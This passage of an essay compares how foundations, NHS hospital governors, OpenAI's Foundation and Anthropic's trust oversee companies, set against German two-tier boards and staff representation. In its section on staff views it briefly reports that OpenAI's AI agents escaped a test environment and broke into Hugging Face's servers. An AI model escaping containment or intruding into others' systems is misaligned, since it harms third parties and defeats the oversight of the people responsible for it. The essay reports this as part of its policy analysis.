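The board and the foundation both supported Doustdar but disagreed about who should oversee the recovery. The Novo Nordisk Foundation (2025) said in its October 21 statement that the board wanted to add a few people with new skills and keep some continuity, while the foundation wanted more extensive change. Nordic Life Science's *Novo Nordisk Board Members leave* (2025) reports that the board's chair, Helge Lund, said the two sides had been unable to reach a common understanding. Lund decided to leave, along with the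 vice-chair and five independent members.

Shareholders met on November 14, just over three weeks later. The foundation held more than 70% of the votes, so it could not lose. Norway's sovereign wealth fund abstained and CalSTRS, the Californian teachers' pension fund, voted against the foundation's candidates, according to Particle News' *Novo Nordisk Foundation Installs Lars Rebien Sørensen as Chair After Shareholder Vote*. Sørensen became chair of the company's board while remaining chair of the foundation. Deccan Herald's *Who's on Novo Nordisk's board after major shakeup* notes that the company did not classify Sørensen, its chief executive from 2000 to 2016, as independent.

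The foundation could not replace the four employee-elected members, because staff choose them. Their share of the board rose from four of 12 members before the meeting to four of nine after it, and each received a committee seat (Novo Nordisk, 2025). The only other member who stayed was the chief executive of the foundation's holding company, so the employee-elected members were the only ones who knew the board's recent work and did not owe their seats to the foundation. But they could not stop the foundation from choosing everyone else, and it planned to propose two more members in March 2026.

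The foundation, as owner, defeated the board quickly and completely. A German supervisory board can refuse individual decisions, but it has no comparable way to replace its own members. However, the dispute was about lost growth, not patients' safety. Sørensen promised to look after the interests of all shareholders, and nothing in the public statements suggests that the old board had neglected the foundation's charitable purpose. The foundation showed that it could protect a mission, but not that it would do so at the expense of sales.

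The double role also makes later oversight harder. If the recovery fails, the foundation will have to judge a board that its own chair leads.

### Governors above a hospital board

NHS foundation trusts provide hospital, mental health and ambulance services in England's public health system. Under English law they are public benefit corporations, but unlike American companies with that name, they have no shareholders. A trust's executives and non-executives (outside directors) sit together on a one-tier board, with a council of governors above it.

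Local people, patients and staff can become members of a trust and elect most of its governors. Local authorities, universities and other organisations appoint the rest. According to figures from 2015 in *Meta Regulation meets Deliberation*, the average trust had about 13,500 members and 30 governors. Public governors made up 53% of the council, appointed governors 23%, staff governors 19%, and patients and carers 5%.

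An NHS foundation trust's council of governors appoints the chair and the other non-executives, can remove them, and sets their pay. The *Survey of NHS foundation trust governors 2014/15* (2015), published by Monitor, the trusts' regulator, explains that a 2012 law added a duty to hold the non-executives to account and to represent the public's interests. The council must also approve mergers and other major transactions. If a trust wants to raise the share of its income from outside the NHS by 5% or more, over half of the governors must agree. On paper, local people and staff decide who supervises a hospital's executives and can stop it from moving away from public health care.

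In Monitor's survey, 74% of the 1,264 governors who answered felt they had the power to hold the board to account and 90% felt well informed, although 26% wanted less technical information. These figures may overstate governors' confidence. If each of the 145 trusts had about 30 governors, fewer than a third of governors answered, and the more active ones may have been more likely to answer.

*Meta Regulation meets Deliberation* (2019) was less positive about governors. It found that their contribution was often mainly symbolic, even though many of them thought they were holding the board to account. The researchers studied four trusts between 2012 and 2014, observing nine council meetings and interviewing eight governors and 57 board members. Executives' reports took up most of the meetings, and chairs often answered criticism by thanking the governor or saying that there was an action plan.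 When governors at one trust complained that they had no part in its strategy, the chief executive told them that they did own it. At another trust, board members blamed poor infection figures on patients bringing infection in from outside.

One reason is that the trust's chair also chairs the council, according to the health service magazine HSJ. The governors can dismiss the chair, but the chair runs their meetings and summarises their discussions. Governors were also unpaid, had trouble understanding performance data and often needed two years to learn the job.

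Governors did learn things that executives' reports left out. Governors at one trust visited wards, talked to patients and discovered that transport was a serious problem, although it was not on the board's list of patients' priorities. NHS Providers' *Beyond Councils of Governors* (2026), based on an event for trust chairs, non-executives and other staff, reports that staff governors gave early warnings of pressure on services during the COVID pandemic. This is some of the best evidence that staff representatives can bring safety information to a board. But participants also said that governors' reports from visits disappeared into a "black hole".

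The worst known failure of care at an NHS foundation trust occurred at Stafford Hospital between 2005 and 2009. The hospital's trust gained foundation status in 2008, while patients were still receiving poor care. Smith and Chambers (2019) credit a campaign group of patients and carers with first exposing the failure. The public inquiry wanted the care regulator to make more use of governors as a source of information, according to Bevan Brittan's *Mid Staffordshire NHS Inquiry*.

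In July 2025 the government announced that it would no longer require trusts to have governors. Its Health Bill, introduced in 2026, would abolish the council's legal powers or give them to the health secretary, who would appoint chairs and non-executives. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Health Bill* (2026) argues that other bodies already do some of the governors' work and that trusts should find more flexible ways to listen to patients and staff.

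MPs debated this in June (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 29*, 2026). Peter Prinsley, from the governing Labour party, could not think of a case in which governors had much influence on a trust. The Conservative Gregory Stafford agreed that many governors had too little power but wanted to give them more instead of abolishing them. Helen Morgan, a Liberal Democrat, warned of "political capture", because one minister would be responsible for appointing 143 chairs and about 1,000 non-executives. The health minister Karin Smyth replied that ministers answer to Parliament for these decisions.

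The House of Lords was still examining the bill in late October, according to the Health Foundation's *Briefing* (2026). The government wants it to become law by April 1, 2027, and has no plans to legislate for a replacement, according to NHS Providers' *Navigating uncertainty around Councils of Governors*.

### Why some overseers can act and others cannot

The Novo Nordisk Foundation and the hospital governors could choose board members, which is also the main power of OpenAI's foundation and Anthropic's trust. How much they could do with that power depended on their resources. Novo Nordisk's foundation has its own staff and investments, and Sørensen had run the company for 16 years. The governors were volunteers who relied on the hospital trust for their papers, their training and even the person who chaired their meetings. An overseer that depends on managers for information and support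 may never learn of a reason to replace anyone.

Having its own money helps a foundation only if that money doesn't depend too much on the company. Suppose a foundation owns the hospital-bed maker and spends its €40 million in annual dividends on medical research. Recalling the beds with the weak side rails would cut the dividends to €10 million a year for two years. The foundation's board might oppose the recall in good faith, because the research could save more patients than the side rails would injure. An AI company's foundation could reason the same way about a risky but profitable model if the profits paid for good causes. It would be less tempted if it had other investments, or if the people who voted the shares were separate from the charity that received the dividends, as at Bosch.

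Overseers also need a mission specific enough that they can tell when the company has broken it. The Carl Zeiss Foundation's 1896 statute, written by the physicist Ernst Abbe, limited executives' pay to ten times the average worker's, which anyone with the payroll could check. The rule on hospitals' outside income is similar, because crossing a known threshold triggers a vote. By contrast, the Novo Nordisk Foundation aims to improve people's health and the sustainability of society and the planet, and the company could defend almost any drug on those grounds. "Develop AI safely" has the same weakness. A rule that no model may be released until named outside testers have checked it for particular dangers would be much easier to enforce, though it would need updating as new dangers appeared.

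Finally, someone has to be able to act when the overseers do not. In a 2010 study of six trusts, summarised in *Hospital governance accountability structure*, hospital directors felt strongly accountable to Monitor, especially for finances, but only weakly to local people. Monitor could intervene in a failing trust, whereas local people could do little beyond voting for governors who might be ignored. Foundations answer to a public authority that enforces their charters, but if a charter says only that the foundation should keep the company going and give money to charity, that authority has no reason to object when the company sells something dangerous.

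## How close are AI companies' oversight bodies to a two-tier board?

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has a two-tier board. Executives and outsiders sit together on each company's board, and a separate body with a public mission chooses some or all of the directors, much as the governors of an English hospital trust do. OpenAI comes closer to the German model because a committee of its nonprofit parent can stop a model release. Anthropic's trust can choose most of the directors but cannot directly block a business decision.

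| | German supervisory board | OpenAI Foundation | Anthropic's trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it appoints | The managers | All the company's directors | Four of seven directors |
| Whom it can remove | Managers, with good cause | Any of those directors | The directors it elected |
| What it can refuse | Transactions on its consent list | Model releases, through a committee | Changes to its own special share |
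| What it hears | Reports required by law | Briefings, and what two observers hear at the company's board meetings | Reports on a model before its release |
| Shared members | None with the management board | Most sit on the company's board | None with the company's board |
| Who can overrule it | Shareholders with three quarters of the votes cast | No investor | The founders and employees together |

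### OpenAI's Foundation and the company beneath it

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later set up for-profit subsidiaries because it needed investors' money. In October 2025 it turned the business into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of the equity but can appoint and remove every PBC director, according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*

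The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in their states, spent about a year reviewing the change. They agreed not to oppose it on several conditions:

- On safety and security, PBC directors must consider only the mission and disregard shareholders' profit.
- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to safety procedures and halt a release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.
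- The committee's chair may not be a PBC director, and within a year the Foundation needed at least two directors without a seat on the PBC board.
- The Foundation must tell the attorneys general in advance about major changes to its governance.

The first condition goes further than German law. The second gives the committee a power that a German board would have only if its consent list included model releases, and investors can't override the committee with a three-quarters vote.

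But OpenAI's managers can release a model unless the committee stops them, whereas a German consent right would require them to get approval first. According to Stokel-Walker, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model and recommends safeguards. The chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates then decides whether the model is safe enough to release, after which the committee can intervene. If the committee learns of a worrying test result on Friday and the release is on Monday, its members have a weekend to understand the problem and agree to stop the release.

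The committee also belongs to a board that shares most of its directors with the board it checks. Bret Taylor chairs both boards, and Altman sat on both when the new structure took effect. Nearly every Foundation director is also a PBC director (Gioino 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*). German law forbids this kind of overlap between managers and supervisors. Silicon Valley Bank and its parent also shared directors. The tax law scholar Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker that directors on both OpenAI boards would find it hard not to be "dazzled by the potential for profits". A board can normally change its committees' members, so the directors on both boards could probably replace a committee that stopped too many releases.

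### The two observers

Two OpenAI Foundation directors, Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, have no vote on the PBC board. Kolter, a machine learning professor, chairs the Safety and Security Committee. Under California's agreement with OpenAI, he may attend all the PBC board's meetings and see the safety information it receives. The Foundation appointed Christiano as a director in September 2026, about a month before the deadline for having two directors without seats on the PBC board. Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to make advanced AI act as people intend. He joined Kolter's committee and became a non-voting observer on the PBC board.

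The observers' seats make up for some of what a two-tier board loses, because observers can watch how executives answer questions. They take no part in the decision, so they don't have to defend it later. Christiano also knows enough to question a safety test in detail, because he led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and evaluated frontier models for the US government.

But observers hear only what the executives tell the PBC board, so they could miss a test result that the executives don't report. The Foundation would need direct access to the people who run the tests, like the access a German bank's risk committee has to the head of risk.

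### What Anthropic's trust can do

Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. The trust has five seats for trustees with no financial interest in the company. Trustees serve one-year terms, with no limit on renewal, and choose new trustees by majority vote. The trust holds a special Class T share, which carries no claim on profits. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed before selling shares to the public, the share lets the trustees elect and remove a majority of the directors.

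*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the trustees in October 2026: Neil Shah, who runs a global health organisation, the national security expert Richard Fontaine, the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. The fifth seat was empty. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, describes the trust as a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trust has been slow to fill vacancies. According to *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the trust had not yet replaced two trustees who left in December 2023 and April 2024, or filled a seat on the company's board. The trustee who left in April was Christiano, now at OpenAI's Foundation.

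The trustees can't order Anthropic to halt the release of a model they believe is dangerous. The company's filing denies them any authority over daily management or strategy, as *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out.

1. The trustees receive reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards before its release, so they may learn of the danger in time. They can advise the board to wait.
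2. If the board does not listen, they can ask the four directors they elected to vote against the release. Those directors don't have to obey, and must by law balance the mission against shareholders' interests.
3. If the directors refuse, the trustees can replace them. Four new directors could outvote the other three, but only if all four agreed and took office before the release.

Even the trust's majority of four is less secure than it looks. One of the four seats has an additional approval requirement, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). Shortly before the company went public, another of the trust's seats was vacant, which left three directors elected by the trust and three by others. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the LessWrong user loops (2026), the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break ties. In a German company, the casting vote belongs to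 the chair of the supervisory board, who can't be a manager.

It is also unclear whether a release must go to the board. The law professor Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen an explicit requirement for this in Anthropic's prospectus. The board has a safety and risk committee, made up of the drug company executive Vas Narasimhan and the former White House official Chris Liddell. But the board's chair is Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, who is also on the committee that hears in advance whom the trustees plan to appoint as new trustees, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* and Zinner. The trustees don't need the committee's approval, but an executive learns early who may be joining the body that oversees the company.

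### Who can overrule the trust

According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the trust's original terms let a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the arrangement without the trustees' consent, and the required majority would rise as the trust gained the right to elect more directors. Anthropic has never published the trust agreement, so outsiders could not tell how large a majority was needed.

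Anthropic's initial public offering in November 2026 moved much of the power to its seven founders. Their jointly owned company holds a single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder questions, however many other shares Anthropic issues. The founders also use it to elect the three directors whom the trust does not choose. If most of the founders can't agree how to vote, the share follows the public shareholders' votes. The share lapses if fewer than three founders remain in the founders' company for 90 days. Anthropic's directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, which will make it harder for a new owner to replace them quickly.

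Employees other than the founders also received a special class of stock. Anthropic planned it as a tie-breaker on some corporate questions, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026). Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

German managers who want to override their supervisory board have to persuade shareholders. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the president are two of the seven founders, so people the trust oversees would help decide whether to overrule it. This arrangement protects the company against reckless trustees and impatient investors, but gives little protection if the founders and staff all want a release that the trustees think is dangerous. Staff may be reluctant to join the founders in such a vote, though their shares would give them a reason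 to.

The courts are also unlikely to stop trustees from neglecting safety. According to Anthropic's lawyers, the company and some long-standing shareholders can sue to enforce the trust's terms. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 article in the Harvard Law Review, points out that these parties might sue trustees who harm the business but are unlikely to sue trustees who let it make money unsafely.

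### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Other large developers have nothing comparable. Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, whose founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold just over half the votes. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta. Elon Musk's xAI started as a public benefit corporation but dropped that status in 2024, and now belongs to SpaceX, which Musk also controls. All these companies have outside directors, but one or two people can dominate the shareholders' meetings those directors answer to, and there is no separate body to defend a mission.

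Companies' published safety frameworks, which explain how they plan to manage the most serious risks from their models, don't make up for this. In December 2025 the French nonprofit SaferAI scored twelve of these frameworks on 65 criteria, including board oversight of risk decisions, and the totals ranged from 8% to 35%. Most of the criteria concerned other matters, such as how a company sets its risk limits, so a low total doesn't prove that its board is weak.

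### How OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and took him back

In November 2023, a six-person nonprofit board controlled all of OpenAI, and investors could not vote on its members. Three were executives: chief executive Sam Altman, president and board chair Greg Brockman, and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were Quora chief executive Adam D'Angelo, technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and AI policy researcher Helen Toner.

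On Friday, November 17, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chair. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board, but gave no examples. Brockman resigned the same day. Microsoft, which had invested $10 billion in OpenAI that year and supplied its computing power, learned of the decision just before the public did.

The board made the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, interim chief executive. Investors and senior staff spent the weekend pressing for Altman's return. On Sunday night the board instead hired Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming company Twitch. Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman and Brockman and assured OpenAI's other employees that it would hire them too. Nearly all of the roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors resigned and brought Altman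 back. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal three days earlier, signed it too.

Late on Tuesday, November 21, the board gave in and reinstated Altman as chief executive. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Taylor and the economist Larry Summers joined him. Altman regained a board seat in March 2024.

People still disagree about why the directors acted. An independent review attributed their decision to a breakdown in trust, not concern about safety. Toner later said that Altman had repeatedly withheld information, and that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Gioino reports that when Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial in 2026, former directors also testified that Altman had misled them. If the former directors were right, the board faced the problem that Adams and Ferreira describe.

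OpenAI's directors had more legal power than a German supervisory board, because they didn't need good cause to dismiss Altman and no shareholders could vote them out. A two-tier structure would have kept the three executives off the board, but the result would have been the same, since all three outsiders voted to dismiss him and the staff could still have threatened to leave.

A good-cause rule might have helped by requiring the directors to assemble evidence they could defend in court, some of which they could have shown to staff and investors. The directors also entered the dispute without a permanent successor or Microsoft's support. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* suggests that the board was too far from the employees' daily work to predict their reaction. Nobody knows how many employees would have left, but Microsoft's offer made the threat easy to make, and the directors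 could not safely ignore it because losing nine tenths of the staff would have left them little to oversee.

### The risk of guardians nobody can remove

In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026) draw a different lesson from the same events. They study what they call self-appointed mission guardians, people who choose their own successors and can override investors for the sake of a mission. A company can reward managers for profit, but benefit to humanity is too hard to measure for it to reward guardians the same way. Investors can't dismiss the guardians either. Such guardians may do too little, which is the usual criticism, but Fried and Reiter argue that they may also do too much, harming both investors and the mission.

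Their main example is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When the consumer goods company Unilever bought it in 2000, the two companies agreed that Ben & Jerry's would keep a board with a majority of independent directors who chose their own successors. These directors would protect the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand, while Unilever would control finances and operations. The board and Unilever settled their disagreements in private for two decades.

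In July 2021 the independent directors announced, against Unilever's wishes, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the license of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel. Several US states sold Unilever investments in response, and Unilever then faced an activist investor and a series of lawsuits. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli company what it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently in Israel and the territories Israel controls, so the directors had helped bring about the permanent sales they wanted to stop. Unilever spun off its ice cream business in 2025.

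Gioino reports that Unilever's market value fell by between $20 billion and $26 billion in the months after the announcement. The boycott probably explains only part of this. Unilever warned investors in July 2021 that rising costs would hurt its profit margins, and its shares fell sharply in January 2022 when investors learned of its £50 billion bid for another company's consumer health business.

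Fried and Reiter see OpenAI as the second case. The directors nearly destroyed the investors' stake, Altman kept his job, and some of the most safety-minded researchers eventually left for new companies that could compete with OpenAI. Fried told Gioino that the directors had "achieved the exact opposite of their mission, as they saw it". He thinks OpenAI's current directors are hardly more constrained, though he doesn't expect them to do anything drastic soon.

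Two cases are not much evidence, and Fried has served as an expert witness in an arbitration related to one of the disputes in the paper. How to interpret the OpenAI case also depends on what would have happened if the board had not tried to remove Altman. Worried researchers might have left anyway. The dismissal also led the attorneys general and the public to scrutinize OpenAI's governance more closely, which may have helped produce the conditions of 2025.

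Fried and Reiter prefer the power that Anthropic's investors had before the public offering, which they call a kill switch, because trustees who can lose their positions have a reason to compromise. They admit that it also makes trustees more likely to do too little. Germany's three-quarters override is milder, since it lets shareholders reverse one decision and leave the supervisory board in place. If Unilever had been able to reverse the Israeli decision through a procedure both sides accepted, the dispute might have ended within weeks.

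They also doubt that guardians at one or two AI companies would do society much good, because rivals without guardians would do the profitable work that the careful companies refused. This objection applies to any form of board oversight that only some companies adopt. It is weaker when a careful company's delay keeps a uniquely dangerous model off the market for a while, and stronger when a competitor is about to release a similar one.

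### The risk that the mission drifts

Most critics worry more about overseers who do too little. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales coined the term "amoral drift" for companies' gradual abandonment of social aims under market pressure, and they explain it with a takeover. Suppose a bidder wants to buy the hospital-bed maker and raise its profit by cutting safety tests. One small shareholder would gain €1,000 from the bid. This shareholder would value preventing the resulting injuries at €1 million, but has only a one in 10,000 chance of casting the deciding vote. Refusing the offer is therefore worth only €100, less than the €1,000 gain, so the shareholder sells. If others reason the same way, the bid succeeds even though nearly all of them dislike what it will do. Managers who expect this may cut the tests themselves to keep the share price up and deter the bidder.

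OpenAI and Anthropic guard well against this kind of pressure, because ordinary shareholders can't take control of either company. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that the greater threat comes from "superstakeholders", the employees and suppliers of computing power who also own valuable stakes. Unlike ordinary shareholders, they can cripple the company by withdrawing their labor or computing power. In 2023 both groups opposed OpenAI's board at once and defeated it without needing a vote. Altman had once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut it off from its servers.

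The article describes its account of OpenAI as partly speculative. Employees may have wanted Altman back because they trusted him, or because the board never explained itself. But the argument does not depend on anyone's motives, because a body that can choose directors still has to keep the staff and the computers, and people who control those can bargain with it.

Both worries about guardians may also share a cause. OpenAI's directors could dismiss the chief executive, but they had no established way to refuse a single release. Overseers with only one drastic power may tolerate many small departures from the mission and then overreact to the next one. The Safety and Security Committee's power to delay one model gives OpenAI's overseers a milder option, as long as they use it before a dispute becomes a crisis.

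Anthropic has partly limited its suppliers' influence. Amazon owned 14.6% of the company after the public offering and Google 13.4%, both in shares without votes on general matters, according to Zinner. But Anthropic has also committed to spending about $900 billion over many years, nearly all of it on computing power and infrastructure, with about $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September 2026. Suppliers' contracts govern when it can draw on some of its financing and what happens if it does not pay rent. Zinner finds no evidence that a supplier has used these rights to pressure the company. Even without such pressure, a director who wants to delay a model for four months will have to explain how Anthropic would pay for computers it has already ordered.

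## How would AI company staff use board seats?

Staff at an AI company could tell its board things about the company's models that few outside directors would discover. It is much less certain that they would vote to delay a profitable model, because many own shares worth more than several years' salary. American law gives them no right to board seats and fairly little protection if they speak up.

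### What staff have said in public

*Researchers United?*, a Brookings commentary by a venture capitalist who invests in AI, argues that staff are well placed to oversee AI companies because they may notice a model's flaws before their leaders do and know which fixes would work. They are also hard to replace. One technologist estimated that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. That number has since grown, but the best researchers could still earn $5 million or more a year. The author suggests that staff press for an elected director and something like works councils. The author doubts that any single employee could stop a release, because executives control the budgets.

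Staff have already used some of this influence. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). The signatories wanted an anonymous way to report risks to the board, regulators and an independent organisation. They also asked companies not to retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other routes had failed. The four signatories who still worked at OpenAI did not give their names.

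A much larger letter, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared on July 28, 2026, with 1,134 signatures from employees of companies building frontier models. Willison (2026) gives a count of 1,324 a few days later. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the letter asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development, in case they are needed. Employees could sign it without defying their employers. Anthropic's chief executive signed it too, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and OpenAI endorsed the idea in a statement quoted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (Mowshowitz). The letter also asked for something that would slow every company at once. It would be much harder for a staff director to vote to hold back one company's model, because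 that would help its rivals.

Another letter from 2026 comes closer to that situation. Nearly 1,000 employees of Google and OpenAI urged their companies to resist pressure from the US military to loosen limits on its use of their models, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. They were asking their own employers to risk losing a large customer.

The strongest warnings have come from people inside Anthropic and OpenAI. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that a senior colleague still at the company publicly agreed. eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that Coxon did not think Anthropic was cutting corners at the time, but feared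 that competition could push even a careful company to take greater risks.

Two months later, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said many employees no longer believed the strongest unreleased models could be released safely, and some wanted the companies to stop training new ones. Employees who knew what a release could do feared executives would choose profit over safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even if that hurt the company.

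These sources are well placed but not a representative sample, and worried people are probably more likely to talk to a reporter. The most worried may also leave, as Coxon did, and then could not vote in a board election. Another Anthropic researcher, quoted by Fortune (2026), said that more senior employees were more concerned. If so, an election open to all staff might produce a less cautious director than a vote among senior researchers.

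Some employees at both companies would prefer to keep the strongest models for internal use. A staff director who shared that view might vote against releasing a model but let the company use it for its own research. A veto over releases would not have prevented the best-known accident so far, which did not involve a release. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

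### What staff own

AI companies pay their staff partly in shares. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025. That October, current and former employees sold $6.6 billion of shares at a $500 billion valuation.

Each of Anthropic's seven founders owns about 240 million shares, according to Lichtenberg. At the offer price of $83, each holding was worth about $20 billion. All seven have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which would leave each with about $4 billion. The pledge reduces their personal gain from a high share price, but a higher price also means more money for the causes they support, so they may still be reluctant to do anything that lowers it. Existing shareholders sold about $2 billion of stock in the public offering, Zinner reports. Employees can now sell more easily because the shares trade on a stock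 exchange.

A share sale was also pending when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. Investors led by Thrive Capital were about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, roughly three times its value early that year. The dismissal put the sale in doubt, and it went ahead after Altman came back. Nearly all the staff had threatened to leave, and although they may have had other reasons, they had a lot of money at stake.

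The risk of losing shares can also keep staff quiet. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and its documents allowed it to cancel the shares of those who refused. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later signed the "Right to Warn" letter, refused although he expected his family to lose about 85% of its wealth. OpenAI then dropped the terms and said it had never cancelled anyone's vested shares.

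Suppose an AI researcher owns $4 million of shares, and the board expects a four-month delay to cut the share price by 5%. The delay would cost the researcher $200,000. A welder on the hospital-bed maker's board who owns no shares would lose nothing from a delay that long unless it threatened jobs. But the researcher has less to fear from annoying management, because a sought-after researcher could find another job within weeks, while the welder may have trouble finding one.

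The researcher's shares would also lose value if an unsafe model ruined the company, but that matters less to someone who plans to sell next month.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and that Wang was a program manager on the safety team. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the AI evaluation nonprofit that OpenAI had asked to investigate the incident independently.

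OpenAI said an investigation had found clear violations of its rules on sensitive information, and told Forlini there was a pattern of misconduct. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), but it did not publish the details.

The three researchers denied wrongdoing in a four-page letter on October 8. Korbak said OpenAI had told him, but not in writing, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Wang said the company accused her of opening an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her access for recruiting work and had not acted on her request to remove it. Balesni believed the company had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In the letter, the researchers also denied leaking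 to the press concerns about OpenAI's ability to monitor its Astra model, and warned that the dismissals were making former colleagues afraid to speak.

Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the evidence. A company has to be able to dismiss anyone who misuses secrets, including safety researchers. But staff who don't know what their dismissed colleagues did wrong can't tell what could get them dismissed too, so even a justified dismissal may discourage them from talking to outside evaluators.

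The fired researchers addressed their letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and two advisory bodies, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). A staff director could have asked to see the investigation's findings and, without disclosing them, told the rest of the staff whether they justified the dismissals.

In Germany, OpenAI would have had to consult any works council before giving notice in writing. If the employees had sued, it would also have had to prove a valid reason in court. A board seat adds limited protection, because the ban on punishing worker directors for their board work does not prevent dismissal for other reasons. Most worker directors are safer because they also belong to the works council. An employer can normally dismiss a works council member only for a very serious reason, and needs the council's consent or a court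 order replacing that consent.

German law might not have protected people who shared secrets with an outside evaluator, because doing so can be a crime even for a worker director. The main difference is that someone other than the employer would have examined the accusation.

### California's reporting channel

California's SB 53, a frontier AI law that took effect in January 2026, gives some staff a way to reach the board without a seat on it. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must let certain employees report serious dangers anonymously. The company must update the employee every month on its response and share reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company does not have to share it with that person.

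The law covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. It forbids companies from retaliating against them for reporting a substantial danger of catastrophe to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to act. A catastrophe here means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

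An engineer outside the safety team who notices a failed test may therefore have no protection under SB 53. The law also doesn't protect contractors, or a safety researcher who goes to METR instead of the authorities. The quarterly deadline for sharing reports with the board is too slow for a release planned for next week. Still, the reporting channel solves part of the information problem, because managers aren't allowed to keep such reports from the board. A staff director could do more by asking what happened after a report was made, and by voting.

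### What American law allows

No federal law gives workers board seats. Senator Elizabeth Warren's Accountable Capitalism Act, first introduced in 2018 but never passed, would have required companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue to let employees elect at least 40% of their directors. That would mean at least three seats on a board of seven like Anthropic's. Clean Slate for Worker Power, a project at Harvard Law School, has also proposed mandatory worker directors.

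A company can voluntarily give its employees board seats. Delaware law allows a company's charter to give one class of shares the right to elect particular directors, and Anthropic's trust elects four directors this way. According to Anthropic's filing, the special shares for its employees carry no claim on profits and can vote only on certain matters. Anthropic would have to change its charter to let holders of these shares elect a director, but it could use the same structure it uses for the trust.

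US law makes it harder for a company to set up a staff committee than to give staff board seats. Section 8(a)(2) of the National Labor Relations Act of 1935 bars employers from dominating or financially supporting a "labor organization", which the Act defines broadly enough to include a staff committee that deals with management over pay, hours or working conditions. Congress wanted to stop employers from creating compliant staff bodies to keep unions out. Siemens later tried a similar tactic in Germany by funding the AUB.

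In 1992 the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the Act, applied this rule to Electromation, an Indiana maker of electrical parts. The Board ordered the company to disband committees it had set up for workers and managers to discuss matters such as absences and pay. Volkswagen had the same problem in Tennessee, where it was open to a German-style works council but its workers would first have needed a union. In 2014 they voted against unionizing by 712 to 626.

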